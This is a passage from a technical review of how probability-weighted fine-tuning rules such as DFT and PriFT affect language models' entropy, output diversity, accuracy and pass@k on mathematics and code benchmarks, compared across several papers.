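Connectives can also determine what comes next. *LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on preserving plausible alternatives during fine-tuning, gives an example from a compound-interest problem. After "Now" and a comma, the model gave "divide", "let" and "we" a third of the probability each. All three could lead to the same division, so losing "let" there would change only the wording. Elsewhere, "let" might introduce a new variable and with it a different method, so a list of words cannot separate the uses that affect the method from those that affect only the wording.

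### Drift away from the base model

In *PriFT*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B with DFT on 10,000 medical exam questions from MedMCQA and tracked the probabilities of the response tokens in 64 held-out examples during training. Early on, the correlation between these probabilities and the base model's fell to about 0.8 and stayed near there. The mean absolute difference between them rose to about 0.18.

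They then sorted the tokens into five equal groups by their probability under the base model and tracked each group's median probability. The medians of the top groups rose quickly to nearly 1, while those of the lowest groups fell towards 0. These examples were not in the training data, so every change in probability came from training on other text.

Training also changed the order of the tokens, so this pattern is not purely an exaggeration of the base model's preferences. The tokens' rank correlation fell to about 0.8, but it would have stayed at 1 if training had only raised high probabilities and lowered low ones. Part of that fall may be trivial, since tokens crowded together near probability 1 can swap places after tiny changes. The rest would be tokens that gained or lost probability against the base model's ranking, and a group median does not show these changes.

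Wang and colleagues also measured the average KL divergence between the base model and the model in training, again on LLaMA-2-7B and MedMCQA. It rose quickly to a high level under DFT and stayed much lower under SFT, even though DFT's individual pushes are never larger than SFT's. SFT's pushes cancel once the model matches the data, as in the 60/40 example, but DFT's do not. The optimiser may also contribute to the gap. AdamW, which Wang and colleagues used for their mathematics runs, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so smaller gradients do not necessarily produce smaller steps.

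KL divergence can rise without sharpening. A model that went from a 90/10 split to a 10/90 split would have a KL divergence of 1.76 from its earlier self and the same entropy. The KL curve shows that DFT moves the model further, and the rank groups show that much of this movement is towards probabilities of 0 and 1.

### The feedback loop

Wang and colleagues attribute the separation to a feedback loop. A token with high probability under the base model gets a large weight, and training raises its probability, which increases its weight in the next update. A token with low probability gets a small weight, which shrinks further if its probability falls.

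The loop is easiest to see in comparison with a frozen-reference weight. For a demonstrated token that had a probability of 0.3 in the base model, the table shows the push on its logit at different current probabilities.

| Weight | Fallen to 0.05 | Still at 0.3 | Risen to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (always 1) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Frozen at 0.3 | 0.285 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| DFT (current probability) | 0.048 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

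Under SFT and under the frozen weight, a token that has lost probability gets a stronger upward push the next time it appears in a demonstration, which tends to bring it back. Under DFT, the push drops to less than a quarter of what it was, so a token that other updates have made less likely is unlikely to recover even if it keeps appearing in the data. DFT's push also declines above a probability of 0.5, which limits how much it reinforces tokens that are already likely. The weaker push on low-probability tokens probably affects diversity more than this reinforcement does.

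As a control, Wang and colleagues repeated the measurements with ordinary SFT, which has no changing weight and so no such loop. The probabilities still drifted from the base model's and the groups still separated, but both effects were weaker. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore causes some of the separation, and DFT amplifies it. This control alone cannot show that the changing weight is responsible, because DFT also differs from SFT in favouring likely tokens. But with the same probability weights frozen at their starting values, the KL divergence stayed close to that of SFT, so favouring likely tokens was not enough to cause the large shift.

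These results come from one small model on one kind of task, which DFT was not designed for. The base LLaMA-2-7B averaged 31.40% on three multiple-choice medical tests, not far above guessing. In mathematics, the Qwen models predict the training tokens much better before fine-tuning, so fewer tokens have the very low probabilities at which the loop does most harm, and the drift could be smaller.

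### Entropy, and the alternatives that disappear

Wang and colleagues measured token entropy in versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the response tokens of 64 held-out math examples. The DFT-trained model had near-zero entropy at a large share of positions, while two models trained with frozen-reference weights had a broader spread. The 64 answers contain thousands of tokens, but tokens in the same answer share a problem and a style, so the effective sample is smaller than the token count. It should still be enough to detect a large effect.

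A large share near zero would also be partly expected without any DFT. Most tokens in a worked solution are nearly forced, such as the second half of a word or a number copied from the line above, and before fine-tuning this model already predicted such text well. The contrast with the frozen-weight models is evidence of sharpening, but the amount of sharpening depends on how many of the same positions were already near zero in the base model.

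The *LP-SFT* experiments avoid this problem by including only positions where the base model had a plausible alternative to the token it wrote. Wang and colleagues started with the base model's own solutions to the 500 problems of MATH-500. At each position, they took the base model's ten most likely tokens, excluded the one written, and kept those with a probability of at least 5%. They then measured what share of these alternatives fell below a probability of 0.1% after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 general instruction examples. The share was between 3.7% and 13.3% after SFT and about 70% after DFT.

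If 16 samples reach the same point in a solution, lowering an alternative's probability from 5% to 0.1% cuts the chance that it appears in at least one of them from 56% to 1.6%. DFT had reduced most of the alternatives to 0.1% or lower.

This measurement is the most informative. It covers both DFT and SFT, and the gap between them is at least fivefold. A general change of style or format after fine-tuning cannot easily explain the gap, since both used the same data. The models were trained on general instructions and tested on mathematics text, so the loss of alternatives extends beyond the subject of the training data. However, training made three passes over the data, compared with one in the mathematics runs in *PriFT*. DFT keeps moving towards a single continuation as training continues, so a shorter run would probably remove fewer alternatives.

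A model can lose alternatives without losing problem-solving ability. In another *LP-SFT* example, four tokens had a probability of 25% each: a plus sign and a minus sign, each with and without a space before it. The entropy is 1.39, as it is for any four equally likely tokens. Only the sign affects the mathematics, and in most derivations only one sign is correct. A model that put all its probability on one token with the correct sign would lose three alternatives and improve. The 70% therefore includes differences in spacing and phrasing, mistakes, and valid steps towards other solutions, in unknown proportions.

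### Lower entropy as a cause of higher accuracy

If DFT lowers entropy and raises single-sample accuracy in mathematics, the lower entropy might cause the higher accuracy. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* provides indirect evidence. Li and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with SFT using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then compared the entropy at each position of the demonstrations with and without these matrices. SFT had raised entropy at some positions and lowered it at others, which fits the calculation that the rises and falls can offset each other.

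Switching off the additions where they had raised entropy improved average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.47% to 22.59%, while switching them off where they had lowered entropy reduced accuracy to 12.59%.

Li and colleagues then trained small gates that could strengthen, weaken or reverse the additions at each position. They trained the gates only to lower entropy on 20,000 demonstrations, with no reward for correct answers. Accuracy rose to 37.84%, compared with 32.81% for a model trained with DFT. Training the same gates with the ordinary SFT loss gave 16.17%, so the gates alone do not explain the gain. They chose the gates' permitted range using test scores, which inflates the result somewhat, but the margin over DFT held when they repeated the training with three random seeds.

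In this model, lowering entropy on given text was enough to produce a gain as large as DFT's. This makes it more plausible that part of DFT's gain comes from sharpening, but it does not prove that the two gains have the same source, because Li and colleagues did not measure the DFT model's entropy.

### How far the likeness to reinforcement learning goes

The histogram by Wu and colleagues also compares DFT directly with RL, by including three methods that learn from the model's own answers. GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) sample answers throughout training, while Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learned from pairs of correct and incorrect answers that the base model generated before training. All three moved token probabilities towards both ends of the scale, as DFT did, but less strongly.

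This supports the view that DFT and the other methods have a similar kind of effect, but only DFT trained on the demonstrations. Under the other methods, the probability of a demonstrated token could fall simply because the model had settled on a different way of solving the problem. For example, if GRPO taught a model to use trigonometry wherever the demonstrations use coordinates, the tokens that open the coordinate solution would drop into the lowest bin. Under DFT, they would drop there if most similar demonstrations opened in some other way. The histogram would look the same in both cases, although the GRPO model had converged on its own successful answers and the DFT model on the most common demonstrations.

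The difference in strength is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues trained with DFT at a learning rate of 0.00005 and with the three other methods at 0.000001, which is 50 times smaller. With AdamW, the size of a step depends mainly on the learning rate, so each DFT step could change the model much more. GRPO's milder effect may therefore be largely due to its lower learning rate rather than the method itself. But on the 1.5B model, GRPO still matched DFT's accuracy while changing the probabilities of the demonstrated tokens less. This suggests that DFT polarises the model more for a given gain in accuracy, at least on the text DFT was trained on.

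A fair comparison of entropy after DFT and GRPO would use checkpoints with equal accuracy and measure each model's entropy as it generates its own answers. None of these studies did that. Wu and colleagues used the training set, *PriFT* used held-out responses, and *LP-SFT* used the base model's solutions. On such texts, a sharpened model may have high entropy after an opening it would never generate, or it may have lost an alternative at a point it would never reach. Its own answers could therefore be more uniform than these figures suggest.

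There is good evidence that DFT sharpens more than SFT, because different groups found this with different models, data and measures. Only a single histogram supports the claim that DFT sharpens as RL does, and it supports only the direction of the change. The size of DFT's effect relative to RL's is not established, but the little evidence there is suggests that DFT sharpens more.

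## Accuracy and pass@k in controlled comparisons

If DFT removes alternatives that could have led to a correct answer, the model should gain less from repeated attempts. Wang and colleagues test this most fully in *PriFT*. They trained several models with SFT and the online rules as baselines for their own frozen-reference rules. They followed the recipe of Wu and colleagues, training for one pass over 100,000 NuminaMath-CoT examples, and tested the models in the same way on the same five benchmarks. Every method used the same examples, learning rate and batch size, so only the token weight differed.

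| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Avg@16 | Pass@16 | Qwen3-8B-Base, Avg@16 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.95 | 64.12 | 29.87 | 66.40 |
| SFT | 23.54 | 55.52 | 23.22 | 55.03 |
| EAFT | 23.06 | 56.75 | 23.58 | 56.08 |
| DFT | 35.89 | 53.86 | 36.36 | 57.41 |
| TALR | 36.70 | 58.06 | 35.07 | 59.18 |
| IDFT | 35.46 | 54.17 | 35.51 | 49.50 |

The accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are within 1.3 points of those Wu and colleagues reported, so another group has reproduced DFT's large gain. DFT, TALR and IDFT, whose weights rise with the token's probability, all beat SFT by 12 to 13 points on both models. EAFT, which weights by entropy alone, scored within half a point of SFT.

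The methods split differently on pass@16. TALR scored above SFT on both models, while DFT scored slightly below SFT on one and slightly above it on the other. All the fine-tuned models, including those trained with ordinary SFT, scored well below their base models. "DFT lowers pass@k" can mean lower than SFT or lower than the base model, and these results consistently support only the second.

DFT clearly gained less than SFT from extra samples. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, going from one sample to 16 added 43 points for the base model, 32 for SFT and 18 for DFT. Dividing Avg@16 by Pass@16 gives the average success rate on problems that a model solved at least once, which was 33% for the base model, 42% for SFT and 67% for DFT. DFT therefore solved about as many problems as SFT, but much more reliably.

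The concentration of correct answers on a few problems is clearest on AIME 2024, where each model made 480 attempts, 16 on each of 30 problems. The published percentages imply that the base model gave about 42 correct answers across 12 problems, while the DFT model gave about 38 across only 4. The SFT model also solved 4 problems, but with only 12 correct answers.

### DFT against SFT

Wang and colleagues write that online weighting often improves Avg@16 but lowers Pass@16, and they cite DFT's deficit of 1.66 points against SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their repeat runs do not support a deficit of that size. Over three random seeds, Pass@16 averaged 55.29 for SFT (standard deviation 0.92) and 55.02 for DFT (standard deviation 1.12), and the difference of 0.27 is about a third of its standard error. The accuracy gap, 36.31 for DFT against 23.28 for SFT, is far too large for variation between seeds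 to explain.

TALR's lead over SFT in Pass@16 also held, at 58.73 against 55.29. This is hard to reconcile with a simple theory that a stronger preference for likely tokens always reduces diversity more, because TALR usually down-weights moderately unlikely tokens more than DFT does. TALR's floor on token weights may explain the result. A demonstrated token with a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 0.001 under DFT but 0.01 under TALR. The experiments didn't test TALR without the floor, so this explanation is a guess. IDFT, which gives very little weight to tokens that conflict with a confident prediction, had the lowest three-seed average, 53.40.

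Weights below 1 also shrink the total loss, which could change the effective learning rate. To test this, Wang and colleagues rescaled the weights to average 1 within each batch, and DFT's Pass@16 rose from 53.86 to 57.81 with almost no change in accuracy. Rescaling within each answer gave 56.47. Either change was enough to move DFT from below SFT to above it, since SFT scores 55.52 and is unaffected by rescaling. However, both rescaled results come from single runs, and the original DFT run was a little below the three-seed average, so some of the rise may be chance.

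The ranking also changed with the model and the training data. Each cell below gives Avg@16, then Pass@16. The last two rows use Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different demonstrations.

| Setting | Base model | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.10 / 57.25 | 17.84 / 50.28 | 31.41 / 54.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.00 / 19.31 | 8.77 / 35.90 | 18.48 / 44.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-1.5B | 18.50 / 49.56 | 9.08 / 39.49 | 18.96 / 43.78 |
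| DeepSeekMath-7B | 16.17 / 47.45 | 12.82 / 42.99 | 20.57 / 45.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.47 / 57.96 | 22.44 / 55.80 | 32.54 / 54.32 |
| ScaleQuest-Math data | 20.95 / 64.12 | 40.08 / 68.44 | 43.60 / 62.72 |
| GSM8K data | 20.95 / 64.12 | 9.50 / 37.32 | 15.66 / 42.84 |

Across seven models, including the two in the first table, DFT had a higher Pass@16 than SFT on five. SFT was higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-14B by about 1.5 points, which is within the variation between seeds.

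The Pass@16 gaps between DFT and SFT are larger on the two alternative datasets, and in opposite directions. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct generated the ScaleQuest-Math solutions, so they probably resemble what Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the same family, would write anyway. SFT on these solutions raised both accuracy and Pass@16 above the base model's. DFT was 3.5 points more accurate than SFT but 5.7 points lower on Pass@16, which is the clearest trade-off in the paper. Training on GSM8K, a set of about 7,400 grade-school problems, damaged the model badly under either method, but DFT was ahead of SFT on both measures.

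Two opposing effects would explain this pattern. DFT gives little weight to unlikely tokens, which protects the model from demonstrations that fit it badly. This keeps up its success rate on many problems and so raises Pass@16. DFT also removes alternatives, which lowers Pass@16. The protection would outweigh this loss when the data match the model poorly, but not when they match it well, because there is then little to protect against. Two datasets are not enough to establish this explanation, and they also differ in size and difficulty.

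### DFT against the base model

Both DFT and SFT lowered Pass@16 below the base model's on six of the seven models. The exception in both cases was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered only 2% of attempts correctly before training, so its Pass@16 had little room to fall. Fine-tuning on these demonstrations therefore commonly lowers Pass@16, with or without a probability weight.

The falls seem to have different causes. In *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, Yu and colleagues measured the average token entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B as it wrote its own answers to the AIME problems, eight per problem at temperature 0.2. Entropy rose slightly above the base model's after SFT and EAFT. It fell after DFT, more than after any other method they tested. So the SFT model solved fewer problems even though its predictions had become less certain. It may have learned to imitate a style of solution that it could not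 carry out reliably, which would spread probability over more errors. DFT avoided much of that damage, but it made the model's predictions more concentrated.

The size of the fall depends heavily on the base model's score, which can vary widely between papers. Wu and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 2.64% for DeepSeekMath-7B before fine-tuning, while Wang and colleagues measured 16.17%. After SFT, the scores were much closer, at 9.82% and 12.82%. SFT therefore appears to improve accuracy greatly in the first paper and reduce it in the second. A base model may be able to solve a problem but give its answer in a form that the checking program cannot read, or it may respond badly to a particular prompt. Fine-tuning on worked solutions removes most of these difficulties.

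### A second set of measurements

Yu and colleagues tested several of the same rules as baselines for RankTuner, their own weighting rule. They used 10,000 NuminaMath-CoT examples instead of 100,000, with the same benchmarks, temperature and number of answers. They don't report averages across benchmarks, so the table gives the means of their five scores, listing Pass@1 (here the same quantity as Avg@16) before Pass@16.

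| Model | Original model | SFT | DFT | TALR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.1 / 57.3 | 23.4 / 57.2 | 34.6 / 53.8 | 37.5 / 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1 / 57.7 | 25.1 / 56.0 | 38.6 / 56.7 | 39.2 / 63.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.7 / 58.1 | 22.7 / 57.2 | 34.4 / 52.9 | 35.7 / 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 12.6 / 53.6 | 17.5 / 46.7 | 30.0 / 53.2 | 31.6 / 56.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 / 11.2 | 6.2 / 32.9 | 10.7 / 30.9 | 10.1 / 35.1 |

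DFT again had much higher accuracy than SFT on every model, but the order in Pass@16 again varied, with DFT ahead on two models and behind on three. TALR beat SFT on all five, as it had in *PriFT*. EAFT was again close to SFT in accuracy, and its Pass@16 was within two points of SFT's on four models and about four points higher on Qwen3-8B.

With a tenth of the data, DFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's Pass@16 to 53.8, almost the same as the 53.9 that Wang and colleagues found. This would be consistent with a model that sharpens early in training and changes little afterwards. Token probabilities followed the same pattern in *PriFT*'s medical experiment. The match could be a coincidence, though, because the two groups' untrained models scored so differently.

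In all five comparisons that the two papers make on Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, DFT had a lower Pass@16 than SFT on Math500, by 2.6 to 4.2 points, and on Minerva Math, by about 6 to 10 points. The averages do not show this pattern. On Olympiad Bench, DFT ranged from 0.3 points lower to 4.9 points higher. These are the three largest benchmarks, and two groups found the same losses, so chance is an unlikely explanation for them. For the three models with 1.5 billion parameters in *PriFT*, DFT scored higher than SFT on both Math500 and Minerva Math.

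The difference may depend on how many problems the model already solves after SFT. A larger model solves nearly 90% of Math500 within 16 attempts, so greater reliability can add few solved problems, while settling on one wrong answer makes it fail a problem in every attempt. A small model fails so often that any rise in its success rate lets it solve more problems. Lucky guesses could also explain some of SFT's lead on the larger models.

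### What the small benchmarks do to the average

The five benchmarks count equally in these averages but differ in size. Olympiad Bench has 675 problems, Math500 has 500, Minerva Math has 272, AMC 2023 has 40 and AIME 2024 has 30. AMC and AIME together contain under 5% of the problems but have 40% of the weight. One AIME problem moves the average by 0.67 points, as much as about 17 problems in Math500.

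In the most quoted result, DFT's Pass@16 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 10.3 points below the base model's, and 7.3 of those points came from 12 problems, 8 in AIME and 4 in AMC. Chance plays a large part with so few problems. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts will solve it at least once in 56% of tests with 16 samples.

The table shows how many of the 1,517 problems each model solved at least once in 16 attempts. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and the benchmark sizes.

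| Model and source | Before fine-tuning | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Wang and colleagues | 1,025 | 983 | 951 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Yu and colleagues | 918 | 985 | 938 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Wang and colleagues | 1,104 | 991 | 989 |
| Qwen3-8B, Yu and colleagues | 952 | 982 | 988 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Wang and colleagues | 929 | 854 | 948 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Yu and colleagues | 899 | 875 | 915 |

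On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT solved 32 fewer problems than SFT in one paper and 47 fewer in the other, a gap of 2 to 3 points. On the 8-billion-parameter models the two methods were level, so DFT's lead of 2.4 points in the *PriFT* average came entirely from the small competitions. DFT was clearly ahead on the smallest model. Counting solved problems is also biased, because Olympiad Bench and Math500 dominate the total, but the two ways of averaging should agree if an effect is large and general.

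The two papers' counts are fairly close for SFT and DFT but differ more for the models before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 1,025 problems in one evaluation and 918 in the other, a gap larger than any difference between the base model and DFT within either row. DFT reduced the number of problems solved if the first figure is right, and increased it slightly if the second is. The first is probably the better guide to what the model can do, because poor prompting or answer extraction can hide ability, but it's hard to see how either could produce correct solutions to a hundred extra problems. If so, DFT lowered the two larger models' coverage by about 5 to 8 points.

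### More than 16 samples

A model that gains less from each extra sample should fall further behind as the number of samples grows. Wang and colleagues plotted pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to k = 64. DFT did well at small k but levelled off sooner than the other methods. Pass@k curves should have this shape when success rates are near 0 or 1 on most problems.

In the main experiment, DFT led SFT by 12 points at k = 1 and trailed by 1.7 points at k = 16, so the two curves crossed in between. Stopping at k = 16 therefore seems awkward, since a tie there doesn't imply a tie at k = 64. Someone who plans to draw four answers per problem would probably still prefer the DFT model, but someone who plans to draw hundreds would need to test that case directly. For RL with small groups of samples, the results at small k are the relevant ones at the start of training.

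### Code, where DFT lost on both measures

The programming results are less ambiguous. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two code models on about 78,000 instruction examples and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems introduced with Codex. Each table cell gives Pass@1 followed by Pass@10.

| Model | Original model | SFT | DFT | TALR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.34 / 69.05 | 40.91 / 53.81 | 36.29 / 42.93 | 36.22 / 43.07 |
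| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.06 / 77.78 | 61.95 / 76.86 | 57.40 / 69.08 | 58.56 / 67.89 |

On HumanEval, DFT was 4.6 points behind SFT with one sample on both models. With ten samples, it was 10.9 points behind on the smaller model and 7.8 on the larger. The gap grew with k, as expected if DFT makes outputs less diverse. TALR did about as badly as DFT, so its good Pass@k results in mathematics didn't carry over to these coding problems. On HumanEval+, which adds stricter tests to the same problems, DFT also trailed SFT on both models, with one sample and with ten.

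A guess is less likely to pass a test suite than to match a short numeric answer, so guessing is a less likely explanation for these scores. The scores contradict Wu and colleagues, who reported that DFT also improved on SFT in code generation. Differences in training data may explain the disagreement, but in mathematics DFT was more accurate than SFT whichever training data was used, though the size of the gain varied.

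### The temperature problem

The mathematics results above all come from sampling at temperature 1.0, which hurts accuracy when a model's distribution is flat. If an answer has 500 tokens, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an unlikely token that ruins the solution, about 61% of answers avoid such an error. Halving that chance raises the figure to 78% without adding to the model's mathematical knowledge. DFT reduces the probability of many unlikely tokens, so it should help in this way. Sampling an SFT model at a lower temperature should do the same, with no change to training.

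Part of DFT's 12-point accuracy advantage might therefore disappear if each model used its best temperature. Yu and colleagues observed that entropy rose after SFT, which makes this more likely because it suggests that a lower temperature would help the SFT model more than the base model.

The available tests at lower temperatures cover other subjects. Wang and colleagues evaluated their own code models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so a flat distribution is not penalized. They averaged results across two standard sets of short programming tasks and two sets of recent contest problems.

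| Method | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.83 | 45.97 |
| SFT | 43.86 | 42.46 |
| DFT | 42.19 | 40.08 |
| TALR | 43.73 | 40.04 |
| IDFT | 44.66 | 42.26 |
| EAFT | 44.76 | 43.05 |

DFT scored below SFT on both models, and all five methods scored below the original. Yu and colleagues also found that DFT scored below SFT on code when sampling, so the reversal from the mathematics results may have more to do with the subject than with the decoding.

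Yu and colleagues also tested their mathematics-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two science question sets at temperature 0.8. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, SFT scored 42.30%, DFT 26.50% and TALR 52.54%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, they scored 25.00%, 27.90% and 29.29%. Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. DFT was close to that on ARC-Challenge, and all three methods were close to it on GPQA. The original model scored well below chance, with 13.46% on ARC-Challenge and 7.86% on GPQA, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. We can infer little about the effect of temperature from these scores.

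A higher temperature might restore some of the alternatives that DFT removes, but a very unlikely token would remain unlikely. If one of two tokens has a probability of 0.1%, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increases that probability to only about 1%. A higher temperature also raises the probability of other unlikely tokens, including wrong ones.

### Comparing the answers themselves

Entropy and pass@k measure output diversity only indirectly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses more direct measures, but does not study DFT. It follows Olmo 3, a family of open models with published training data and intermediate checkpoints, through ordinary SFT, preference training and RL, sampling 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 on 15 tasks.

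One of their measures counts distinct word sequences. Another uses a separate model to turn each output into a vector that represents its meaning, then averages the distances between pairs. They also use these vectors to calculate the Vendi score, an effective number of different outputs, which is 1 if all 16 are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common. Another measure uses a classifier to detect whether two outputs contradict each other.

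The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about diversity. On a story-writing task, the word-sequence score of the model trained to reason step by step rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during post-training, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. Counting distinct phrases after DFT could mislead in the same way.

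Pass@16 can stay almost unchanged when output diversity collapses. On grade-school mathematics, all the Olmo models solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Single-attempt accuracy was 56% for the base model and 93% for the final reasoning model. However, the reasoning model's 16 answers amounted to only about 1.3 different ones by the Vendi score. Taking the most common of the 16 answers added 24 percentage points to the base model's accuracy and 0.4 to the reasoning model's. The reasoning model had little room to improve, and its samples mostly repeated each other.

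A model can lose diversity simply by making fewer mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On the mathematics tasks, 57% to 64% of the drop in diversity remained. On HumanEval less than 10% did, so nearly all of the apparent collapse there came from the loss of wrong programs. A comparison of DFT with SFT would need the same correction. The SFT version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was wrong on 76% of its attempts and the DFT version on 64%, so a measure taken over all answers would count SFT's additional mistakes as diversity. The comparison should also use the same problems and the same number of correct answers for each model, because the Vendi score can rise with the number of answers alone.

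Even the corrected measure does not count the different methods a model uses. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning traces before scoring, so they measured only the variety of final answers. Distance in meaning also depends on wording and notation, so two solutions that use coordinates might be further apart than one that uses coordinates and one that uses trigonometry. To find out whether a model has lost methods, someone has to label the method in each correct solution, by hand or with another model, and count the different methods per problem.

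Wang et al. and Yu et al. base their claims about diversity after DFT on entropy and pass@k. Neither group compared the content of the solutions, so their results don't show whether DFT narrows the range of methods a model uses or mostly makes it repeat the same wording and final answer. Both groups already sampled 16 answers to each of about 1,500 problems, so comparing the methods in those answers would require no further training.

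## Experiments that change the weight to keep diversity

Compared with SFT, DFT gives almost no signal on tokens the model gives low probability, uses weights that change as the model changes, and moves the model further from its starting point. Any of these differences could explain why a DFT model gains so little from extra samples. Several groups have since changed one of these features while keeping others fixed, mostly to improve scores. Their variants also test what causes the loss of diversity.

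### The same formula with frozen probabilities

The cleanest test changes only the source of the probability. In *PriFT*, Wang and colleagues propose a method called PriFT-prob, which is DFT with the weight frozen at the base model's probability:

PriFT-prob loss = −Σₜ pₜ(base) · log pₜ

The two rules are identical on the first training step. The trainer has to run the base model on the training data only once, because it can store one number per token.

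On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change raised Pass@16 from 53.86 to 68.62 and Avg@16 from 35.89 to 39.65. The table gives the results for all seven models.

| Model | PriFT-prob, Avg@16 / Pass@16 | Avg@16 against DFT | Pass@16 against DFT | Pass@16 against base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.65 / 68.62 | +3.8 | +14.8 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.65 / 63.77 | +0.3 | +6.4 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.75 / 63.03 | +0.2 | +8.7 | +5.1 |
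| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.38 / 63.71 | 0.0 | +9.5 | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-1.5B | 21.74 / 52.52 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +3.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 19.59 / 49.34 | −1.0 | +4.0 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.88 / 46.13 | −2.6 | +1.8 | +26.8 |

Pass@16 was higher with PriFT-prob than with DFT on all seven models. Accuracy changed by a point or less on four of them, and the other three showed a mix of gains and losses. DFT reduced Pass@16 below the base model's level on six of the seven models, while PriFT-prob did so only on Qwen3-8B-Base.

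The gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is far larger than the variation between seeds. Over three runs, PriFT-prob averaged 68.49 on Pass@16 and DFT averaged 55.02, with standard deviations of about 1. A smaller effective learning rate cannot explain the gain, because PriFT-prob still led DFT by 10 to 14 points when Wang and colleagues rescaled the weights to average 1. The gain appears on all five benchmarks, although the two small competitions inflate the average. By the same count as before, the PriFT-prob model solved 1,094 of the 1,517 problems at least once, compared with 951 for DFT and 1,025 for the base model.

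PriFT-prob also restored most of the gain from repeated sampling. Going from one sample to 16 added 29 points, compared with 32 for SFT and 18 for DFT. On the ScaleQuest-Math data, where DFT had raised accuracy but lowered Pass@16, PriFT-prob beat SFT on both, with an accuracy of 46.70 and a Pass@16 of 69.96. On the GSM8K data, its Pass@16 was only 49.42, better than DFT but far below the base model, so freezing the weights does not make up for a poor training set.

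Some of the benefit has little to do with diversity. Wang and colleagues evaluated code with greedy decoding, which produces one answer per problem and so cannot benefit from diversity. PriFT-prob still averaged 55.25% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, compared with 42.19% for DFT and 51.83% before training. On Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, it beat DFT by a smaller margin, 2.9 points, and scored below the original model. Freezing the weight seems to do less damage to the model's existing abilities, which alone would raise Pass@16.

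### Keeping tokens by their rank

A token's raw probability is a crude measure of how well the base model supports it. The best continuation may have a probability of 0.95 in one position and only 0.1 in another because the second position allows more choices. Wang and colleagues' other method, PriFT-mass, adds up the base model's probabilities for the demonstrated token and every other token that is no more likely. If the total is at least 0.5, the demonstrated token gets full weight, and otherwise it gets none.

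PriFT-mass adds the probability of the demonstrated token to those of all other tokens that are no more likely. Suppose the base model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the demonstration contains the second token, the total is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 and training keeps it. If it contains the third, the total is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and training ignores it. A token with probability 0.1 has a total of 1 when it ties with nine others, but only 0.1 when a single rival has 0.9. PriFT-mass can therefore distinguish a choice among equally likely tokens from a case where the model strongly prefers a different token, which DFT's weight cannot do.

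PriFT-mass reached 40.67 on Avg@16 and 69.60 on Pass@16 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 39.21 and 65.58 with Qwen3-8B-Base. Over three seeds with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its Pass@16 was 68.72, no different from PriFT-prob's. Wang and colleagues also varied the threshold on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The method becomes SFT at a threshold of 0 and trains on nothing at 1. The best results came near 0.5.

A high Pass@16 does not prove that a rule keeps every plausible alternative. PriFT-mass has one of the highest Pass@16 scores, yet it can remove an alternative as completely as DFT does. In a choice between two tokens, the less likely one always has a total below 0.5, unless they tie, so PriFT-mass gives no weight to demonstrations of it and trains only towards the other. In the earlier 60/40 example, a model that started at 30/70 would end up always producing B, even though most demonstrations show A. Pass@16 may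 stay high because training is too short in practice for this collapse to finish, or because the base model's preference varies enough between problems that each solution method survives on some of them.

### Other sources for the weight

Unlike DFT, PriFT-prob uses fixed weights and takes them from the base model. Wang and colleagues tried several references that separate these two differences.

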